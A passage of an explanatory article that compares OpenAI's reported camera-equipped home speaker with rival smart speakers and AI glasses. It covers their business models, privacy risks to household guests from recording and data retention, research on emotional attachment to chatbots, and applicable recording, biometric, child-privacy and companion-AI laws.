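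Rokid lets people choose which AI assistant they use, and an Omdia analyst quoted by TelecomLead thinks this has helped the company sell abroad. A company like this could be OpenAI's customer as well as its competitor. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so it will mostly compete with Chinese companies like Rokid in other countries.

Xiaomi, Baidu and Alibaba also sell smart speakers in China. Xiaomi's speakers can control the lamps, air conditioners and rice cookers that the company makes, an advantage OpenAI has no obvious way to copy.

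### The devices side by side

OpenAI has not confirmed any of the speaker's features or its price.

| Device | Price | Sensors | AI | What it does unasked | Where processing happens | Availability and sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo Studio with Home Camera | $249.99 | Camera, four microphones, presence and temperature sensing | Alexa+, using Nova, Claude and other models | Gives reminders and alerts about the house | Partly on the speaker, mostly on Amazon's servers | On sale; "hundreds of millions" use the new Alexa on all devices |
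| Google Home Speaker | $99.99 when announced | Microphones | Gemini | Runs routines the owner has set up | Mostly on Google's servers | Google planned to release it in spring 2026 |
| Gemini glasses | From $395 | 12-megapixel camera, microphones | Gemini | Little; mainly answers requests | On the phone and Google's servers | Orders open; on sale from 10 December |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | From $379 | Camera, microphones | Meta AI | Reads out incoming messages | On the phone and Meta's servers | On sale; Meta shipped 3.4 million AI glasses of all kinds in the first half of 2026 |
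| Apple HomeView | $299 | Camera with face recognition, microphones | Siri, using Gemini models | Recognises people in front of it | On the device and Apple's servers | Launch set for 13 November; not sold in the EU |
| OpenAI's speaker | $300 to $400 (unconfirmed) | Camera, microphones, other sensors (unconfirmed) | ChatGPT (unconfirmed) | Offers help based on emails and surroundings (unconfirmed) | Probably OpenAI's servers (unconfirmed) | Not yet unveiled; reported for 2027 (unconfirmed) |

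At the reported price, OpenAI's speaker would cost at least $50 more than Amazon's and could cost more than any other device in the table. Buyers would pay extra for the design, the battery and, above all, a better assistant.

### How each company makes money

Amazon sold its early Echo speakers at or near cost and expected to profit when owners shopped by voice or signed up for its services. Most owners used only the free features, which helps explain why the devices business lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021. Amazon began cutting many jobs in that business in late 2022.

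Amazon has since changed its approach. The cheapest new Echo Dot costs $99.99, while the 2022 model cost $49.99. The new model adds a built-in hub that connects directly to smart-home products, but the higher price suggests that Amazon is less willing to lose money on each sale. Amazon has also tied the assistant to a subscription. Dell, which sells the Echo Studio, tells customers that they need either Amazon Prime or a separate Alexa+ plan, which cost $19.99 a month when Amazon introduced it.

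Shopping is still part of Amazon's plan for Alexa+. Futurum Group's *New Amazon Devices Signal the Expansive Market Potential of Alexa+* describes the assistant as a funnel to subscriptions, services and purchases. Amazon had the same hope for the original Alexa, though the new version at least understands more complicated requests. Amazon doesn't report profits for its devices separately, so outsiders can't tell whether they still lose money.

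Google gets most of its revenue from advertising. Its speaker brings in some money from hardware and subscriptions, and it also keeps people asking Google questions when many have started asking ChatGPT. Google has to share the proceeds from the glasses with Samsung and the eyewear brands, and the companies haven't published the terms.

Meta depends on advertising even more. Its Reality Labs division, which makes headsets and glasses, lost about $19 billion in 2025, so Meta's other businesses are still funding the glasses. In most countries, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads to show them since December 2025, which gives it another reason to want as many people as possible to wear the glasses.

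Apple has the simplest business. It earned a gross margin of roughly 37 percent on its products in its 2025 financial year, and it also sells music, storage and other services to the people who buy them. It can therefore afford to sell a HomeView to someone who never buys anything through it.

OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, from companies that pay to use its models and, since 2026, from ads in ChatGPT. A speaker could help most with subscriptions. If one buyer in three kept a $20-a-month Plus plan for a year longer than they otherwise would, OpenAI would earn an average of $80 more per speaker. That might cover the running costs for people who use it lightly, but probably not for a household that talks to it all day.

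### At home or on the face

Far more people own a smart speaker than a pair of AI glasses. Amazon said in February 2025 that there were 600 million Alexa devices in the world, including televisions and products from other companies. That averages 60 million a year over ten years, compared with the 8.7 million AI glasses that makers shipped in 2025.

The speaker market is old, however, and in some places it is shrinking. The research firm RUNTO found that sales in China fell by about a quarter in 2024, to roughly 16 million units. Even so, that was almost twice the number of AI glasses sold worldwide in 2025.

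Shipments of AI glasses are growing faster, but research firms disagree about how fast. Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) reports shipments of 4.2 million in the first half of 2026, 127 percent more than a year earlier. Tang's *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports growth of 263 percent for the same period, using Counterpoint Research data.

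Counterpoint and Omdia also seem to disagree about whether shipments rose or fell after Christmas. Counterpoint found that shipments of glasses without a display, 96 percent of the total, were 22 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025 (Horne, 2026, *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*). Omdia's numbers imply that total shipments fell by nearly 40 percent. If 4.2 million is 127 percent growth over a year earlier, makers shipped about 1.9 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves 6.8 million for the second half. EssilorLuxottica's total of more than 7 million for 2025 fits Omdia's account better, and a dip after Christmas is normal for consumer electronics.

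IDC expects companies to ship about 13.6 million smart glasses without displays in 2026 and 27.3 million in 2030. Both figures are far below the 100 million a year that Qualcomm's chief executive thought likely by 2026 or 2027.

Not every device worn on the face has sold well. Shipments of XR headwear (virtual reality headsets and glasses that show the wearer a screen) fell 38.7 percent to 1.9 million in the first half of 2026, according to Omdia figures in MacTech (2026). Glasses made up a larger share of that total than before, so headset shipments fell further, by roughly half. Meta's successful glasses are much lighter and cheaper than headsets, and look like something people might wear anyway.

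Smart glasses probably owe much of their success to the number of people who already need glasses or sunglasses. A smart pair replaces something they would have bought, whereas a pendant or pin is one more thing to charge and carry. Ray-Ban Metas are also a camera and a pair of headphones, and nobody knows how many of the millions of people who bought them wanted the AI.

For a company with no experience in hardware, a home speaker is a safer first product than glasses. A speaker needs no prescription lenses, doesn't have to suit anyone's face, and can draw power from the wall. It also avoids restrictions on wearing cameras in public, such as those Norway plans. But the home market offers slower growth, and Amazon already sells a similar product at a lower price. Glasses would give OpenAI more of the context it wants because they go where the wearer goes. But The Information expects OpenAI's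 pair to be ready for mass production in 2028, and by then Meta will have been selling its Ray-Ban Meta line for five years.

### OpenAI's advantages and disadvantages

OpenAI's biggest advantage is that about a billion people use ChatGPT. Many of them already ask it long, open-ended questions of the kind Amazon wants them to ask Alexa, and it remembers what they have told it. A speaker that could continue a conversation they started on their phone the day before would be useful on the first day.

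OpenAI's models are a smaller advantage than they might seem. Apple and Amazon pay to use other companies' models, so they can get better ones without developing them, and Google makes its own. Like Google, OpenAI can design the model, the voice and the device together more easily than Apple or Amazon can.

OpenAI also has no older product to protect. Amazon has to make Alexa+ work for people who have used the same short commands for ten years and will be annoyed if turning off a lamp takes a second longer. Apple has little reason to build something that makes people use their iPhones less. OpenAI can have its speaker do fewer things and do them differently.

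OpenAI is well behind its competitors in manufacturing. Meta and EssilorLuxottica already make millions of glasses a year, while OpenAI's only product on the market is the Codex Micro keypad. OpenAI also has no shops, whereas Apple has more than 500 and EssilorLuxottica owns chains such as LensCrafters and Sunglass Hut, where staff can fit customers with smart glasses during an ordinary visit to the optician.

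Amazon is the largest online retailer in the United States and could refuse to sell OpenAI's devices. In 2015 it stopped selling the Apple TV and Google's Chromecast, which competed with its own streaming devices, and it didn't bring them back until late 2017. Amazon might hesitate to do that again now that regulators watch it more closely. OpenAI could sell through other retailers, and it can also sell directly through ChatGPT, which few hardware start-ups could match.

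Amazon's lead in the smart home has narrowed. The new Echo Dot connects to thousands of lights, locks and thermostats, and Amazon spent years persuading manufacturers to support Alexa. But since 2022, many of those manufacturers have also supported Matter, a standard that lets products from different companies work together. If OpenAI adopts it, its speaker could control many of these devices from the start, though older ones may need separate connections.

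OpenAI can do much less about the advantage Apple gets from making the phone. Voorhees notes that the HomeView gives people access to their calendar, reminders and Apple Music. Apple makes all of those services and the phone, so its customers have very little to set up. OpenAI will have to ask its customers to connect their accounts one by one.

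## Privacy and emotional attachment with a device that watches and listens

Asking a family to put a camera and microphones where they eat and talk is a much bigger request than asking them to connect a few accounts. The speaker Constantin described would also learn from its owner's emails and move as if it were alive, which raises questions about emotional attachment as well as privacy.

OpenAI has not published privacy terms for the speaker. Its rules for ChatGPT's voice feature are the best guide to how it might handle the recordings, though it could write different rules for a device that sits in a kitchen all day.

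### A visitor in the kitchen

Suppose a woman is cooking with the speaker's help when a neighbour comes in and mentions that she is waiting for biopsy results. The neighbour is talking to her friend, but the conversation with ChatGPT is still open, so the microphones pick up the remark and the speaker sends it to OpenAI's servers.

The software may detect that a remark was meant for someone else, but only after receiving it. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, the current system works best with one person and may respond when people are talking to each other.

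OpenAI keeps the audio for 30 days and the transcript for as long as the chat stays in the owner's history. The transcript may be wrong, especially when people talk over each other. If a neighbour shares medical news, a garbled version could remain after the recording that would correct it is deleted. ChatGPT might also save in its memory that the neighbour is ill.

OpenAI may train its models on the transcript unless the owner has opted out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Even if she has opted out, rating one of ChatGPT's answers can make the whole conversation available for training. OpenAI uses the audio only if she chooses to share it, and its staff may then listen to the clips.

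OpenAI says authorised employees and contractors may view a user's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help the user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It asks people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review. Users can follow that advice when typing, but they can't control what a neighbour says near a microphone in their kitchen.

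| Stage | OpenAI's current rule for ChatGPT voice | Did the owner agree? | Did the visitor agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up the remark | Audio goes to OpenAI while a conversation is open | Yes, by starting the conversation | Only if she knows it is on and keeps talking |
| Keeping the sound | 30 days | Yes, under the terms | No |
| Keeping the transcript | Until the owner deletes the chat, then up to 30 days more | Yes, under the terms | No |
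| Training on the transcript | Allowed unless the owner opts out | By leaving the setting on | No |
| Training on the sound | Only if the owner shares it | Only if she opts in | No |
| Review by staff or contractors | Allowed for the four reasons above | Yes, under the terms | No |
| Disclosure to a court or the authorities | When the law requires it, and in some other cases | Yes, under the terms | No |

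The neighbour has no account, so she can't see or delete the transcript, though she can ask her friend to. In some places she could also make a legal request to OpenAI, but the company would have to search someone else's account for a single remark that may not have her name attached. OpenAI already accepts information about people who have never dealt with it. Its *US privacy policy* (2026) explains that when a user connects an address book, the company uploads the details of everyone in it.

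OpenAI needs the user's permission to train on video clips, but it may train on images in a chat unless the user opts out. If the speaker's camera took a still picture of the yoghurt tub with the neighbour standing behind it, the weaker opt-out rule might apply.

OpenAI could delete the speaker's audio much sooner. In ChatGPT's older Standard voice mode, it normally deletes the audio once it has a transcript. It does the same for businesses that record meetings, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*. But it keeps the audio of dictated messages as long as the chat itself, according to OpenAI's *Voice Dictation*. OpenAI's rules for similar recordings differ too much to safely predict which one it will choose for the speaker.

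OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the speaker will listen between conversations, recognise people by their faces or voices, store pictures, or have a switch that physically disconnects the microphones.

It is also unclear how guests will find out that the device is on. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's telephone version of ChatGPT opened each call with a spoken notice that included "Our conversation may be reviewed for safety". A speaker could play a similar message, but playing it whenever someone walked in would disrupt the calm that Altman has promised. A light would be less intrusive, but guests would have to know what it means.

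### What happened to other recordings

Amazon's handling of Alexa recordings is a reason to be cautious about promises to delete data. In 2023 the US Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default. According to the FTC, when parents asked Amazon to delete the recordings, it removed files from some databases but kept transcripts elsewhere. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. For at least a year, 30,000 Amazon employees had access to users' recordings, many of whom didn't need it.

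Amazon also failed to delete all of its users' location data. The FTC says the company discovered the problem in early 2018 but didn't fully fix it until early 2022.

Under the settlement described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon had to pay $25 million and delete children's profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep them. Amazon denied breaking the law. The penalty comes to about $31 per child profile, which is trivial for Amazon, so the restrictions on its use of recordings probably matter more.

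In a related case, Amazon's home camera company, Ring, agreed to pay $5.8 million. The FTC alleged that Ring let employees view customers' videos and used the recordings to train algorithms without consent, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Until 28 March 2025, customers could set certain Echo speakers to turn spoken commands into text on the device, so that the recordings never reached Amazon. The company ended the option because it was adding cloud-based generative AI features to Alexa, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature*. Amazon told customers that fewer than 0.03 percent of Echo users had chosen it, KIRO 7 reported. Many owners may never have heard of the setting, though, and it didn't work on every Echo.

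Amazon switched the affected speakers to a setting that sends recordings to its servers and deletes them afterwards, according to SC Media's *Amazon to remove local voice processing for Echo devices*. Owners had bought a device that could keep voice recordings in the home, and Amazon removed that option with a software change. OpenAI could likewise remove any protection that depends on software.

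A court can also override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted, as evidence in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit. The order covered free accounts and most paid ones, but not those of large businesses and universities. OpenAI fought the order as an overreach. Someone who deleted a chat that June would reasonably have expected it to be gone within 30 days, but OpenAI had to keep a copy.

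The obligation to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that Judge Ona Wang formally lifted it on 9 October. It adds that the logs already saved remained available for the case and that OpenAI still had to preserve data from accounts flagged by The New York Times. OpenAI said in an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it would continue to store some data from April to September 2025, with access limited to a small legal and security team.

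The newspapers and authors suing OpenAI then obtained many other conversations. In January 2026 a second judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The plaintiffs had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had proposed 20 million instead, but it later wanted to release only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

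In the January ruling, the judge reasoned that ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily, unlike people caught on a secret wiretap. That reasoning is fair for someone who types a question into an app, but it fits the neighbour much less well, since she never chose to tell OpenAI anything. Removing names may not hide her identity, because a friend who read about the biopsy, the soup and the street could easily guess who she was.

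### Does talking to ChatGPT make people attached to it?

Many people already talk to AI about personal matters. A survey in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet make significant emotional or social use of AI. Half of these users said it made them feel better when they were stressed or upset, according to the Korean news report *사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026). The report also describes a survey of 1,110 young Korean job seekers, in which 26 percent said they turned to AI first with a problem. Friends ranked first at 31 percent, and family ranked third at 18 percent.

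In the largest recent survey, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) reported that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. Most were not especially impressed, and in most countries more people gave the relationship a medium rating than any other. About 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

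People who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup surveyed people only once, so its data can't establish which came first. Lonely people may look for company from a chatbot, or time with a chatbot may leave less time for friends. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also cause both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or, better still, randomly assign who uses AI and how.

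MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI published an experiment of that kind in March 2025. They had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. Voice at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and emotional dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users, particularly with the neutral voice.

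People who used ChatGPT more were also lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers controlled the format and subject of the conversations but not how long people chose to talk, so this finding has the same weakness as Gallup's. The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT. Most participants used ChatGPT for only a few minutes a day, whereas a speaker in the kitchen could talk to its owner all day and could reportedly start conversations itself.

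In December 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk of the UK's AI Security Institute and her colleagues released experiments with 3,532 people that varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged a relationship with the user. Stronger encouragement tended to make people more attached, up to a point. A month of daily emotional conversations brought no measurable improvement in psychological health. This suggests that if OpenAI designs its devices as companions rather than brisk tools, it could increase customers' attachment without doing them any good.

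Strong attachment seems to be rare among ChatGPT's users so far. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of them showed signs of heightened attachment in a given week. But 0.15 percent of a billion people would be 1.5 million.

### What a moving body adds

People readily see intentions in things that move. In a 1944 experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as if they were living characters. A speaker that turns towards its owner would probably get a similar reaction, even from people who know that a motor turns it.

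It is harder to establish whether this leads to a stronger bond. In 2015 Jamy Li reviewed 33 experiments with robots and found that people generally responded better to a robot in the room than to one on a screen, and that they found the robot in the room more persuasive. That persuasiveness would be useful if the speaker were reminding someone to take a pill, but more worrying if it were recommending a purchase.

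The closest test of the effect of movement used Paro, a robotic baby seal for people with dementia. In a study published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues divided 415 residents of 28 Australian care homes into three groups. One group had sessions with Paro, another had the same seal with its robotic features turned off, and the third received ordinary care. Residents with the working seal talked to it and looked at it more than those with the motionless one did, but the working seal was no better at improving mood or reducing agitation.

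The robotics held people's attention but added little comfort beyond that of a soft toy. The working Paro also makes sounds and responds to touch, so the trial can't isolate the effect of movement. Most of OpenAI's customers won't have dementia, and a metal doughnut that shifts slightly while it talks is much less like an animal than Paro. There seems to be no good evidence yet on whether such movement makes people more attached to a voice they already like.

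Attachment gives a company more power to upset its customers. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users mourned it as a lost friend, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Children who had Moxie, a $799 companion robot that talked and moved, faced something worse when its maker, Embodied, ran out of money in December 2024 and announced that the robots would soon stop working. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children.

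### Company, access and a shutter

Some people could gain a lot from such a device. In experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The researchers measured the effect only over minutes and days, and it may not last longer. New York State's Office for the Aging, which gives the talking robot ElliQ to older residents, reported in 2023 that loneliness among users had fallen by 95 percent. That figure came without a comparison group, and people who agree to live with a robot may be unusually keen on it. Still, someone who otherwise speaks to nobody all week has less to lose from a chatbot than a teenager with friends does.

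For disabled people, the sensors can be the main reason to buy the device. A blind person could hold up a letter and ask what it says, as many already do with the AI in the phone app Be My Eyes. Someone who can't easily get out of bed could turn off the lights or call for help. Both may reasonably accept more recording than a person who only wants cooking tips, but their carers and visitors will also be within range of the sensors.

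Two design choices would reduce the risks for everyone. Processing speech on the device itself could keep most talk inside the house, with the device contacting OpenAI only for questions it couldn't handle. A small program on the device could discard speech addressed to somebody else. The program would still make mistakes, and on-device processing offers no protection once the owner asks for something that needs OpenAI's larger model.

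A sliding cover over the camera is crude but easy to trust, because a guest can see that it is closed, a blind owner can check it by touch, and OpenAI can't open it with a software update. The microphones need a separate switch that cuts their power. Covering the camera or switching off the microphones also makes the speaker less helpful, because it can't detect as much about its owner's life. People who bought it for help based on that information will probably leave the sensors on.

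### Laws that already apply

American law on recording conversations varies by state. Under the federal Wiretap Act, one participant's consent is usually enough, so a device's owner can generally let it record conversations she takes part in. California and about ten other states require everyone's consent to record a private conversation, and in California a person recorded illegally can sue for $5,000 per violation. If the owner leaves the room and two guests keep talking, the device may be recording without the consent of anyone in the conversation, which could violate even the federal law.

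These laws mostly cover deliberate recording, and companies argue that accidental activation is different. Even so, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that Siri had recorded conversations by mistake, though it denied wrongdoing.

If a device recognises people, other rules apply. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a face scan or voiceprint, and people can sue for $1,000 to $5,000. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog, Aibo, in the state because the dog recognises faces. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) largely exempts what people do privately at home, but the exemption wouldn't cover OpenAI, which would need a legal basis for processing the neighbour's words. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to tell people they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.

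Children are the most immediate legal difficulty. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), on which the Alexa case rested, requires companies to notify parents and obtain verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Companies can keep the data only as long as they reasonably need it, and must delete it if a parent asks. The law applies to services aimed at children and to companies that know they are dealing with a child. OpenAI says in its privacy policy that its services are not for children under 13 and that it does not knowingly collect their data. That claim is plausible for an app with a login, but much less so for a kitchen speaker that hears a six-year-old's questions every morning. OpenAI would probably need child profiles and parental consent, as Amazon has.

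Laws on companion chatbots are newer. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, covers AI that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. It requires companies to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and has similar requirements. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The law exempts smart speakers with voice assistants, but only if they neither sustain a relationship from one conversation to the next nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A basic speaker that sets timers clearly qualifies, but OpenAI would find it hard to claim the exemption for one that remembers its owner,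 starts conversations and moves as if it were alive.
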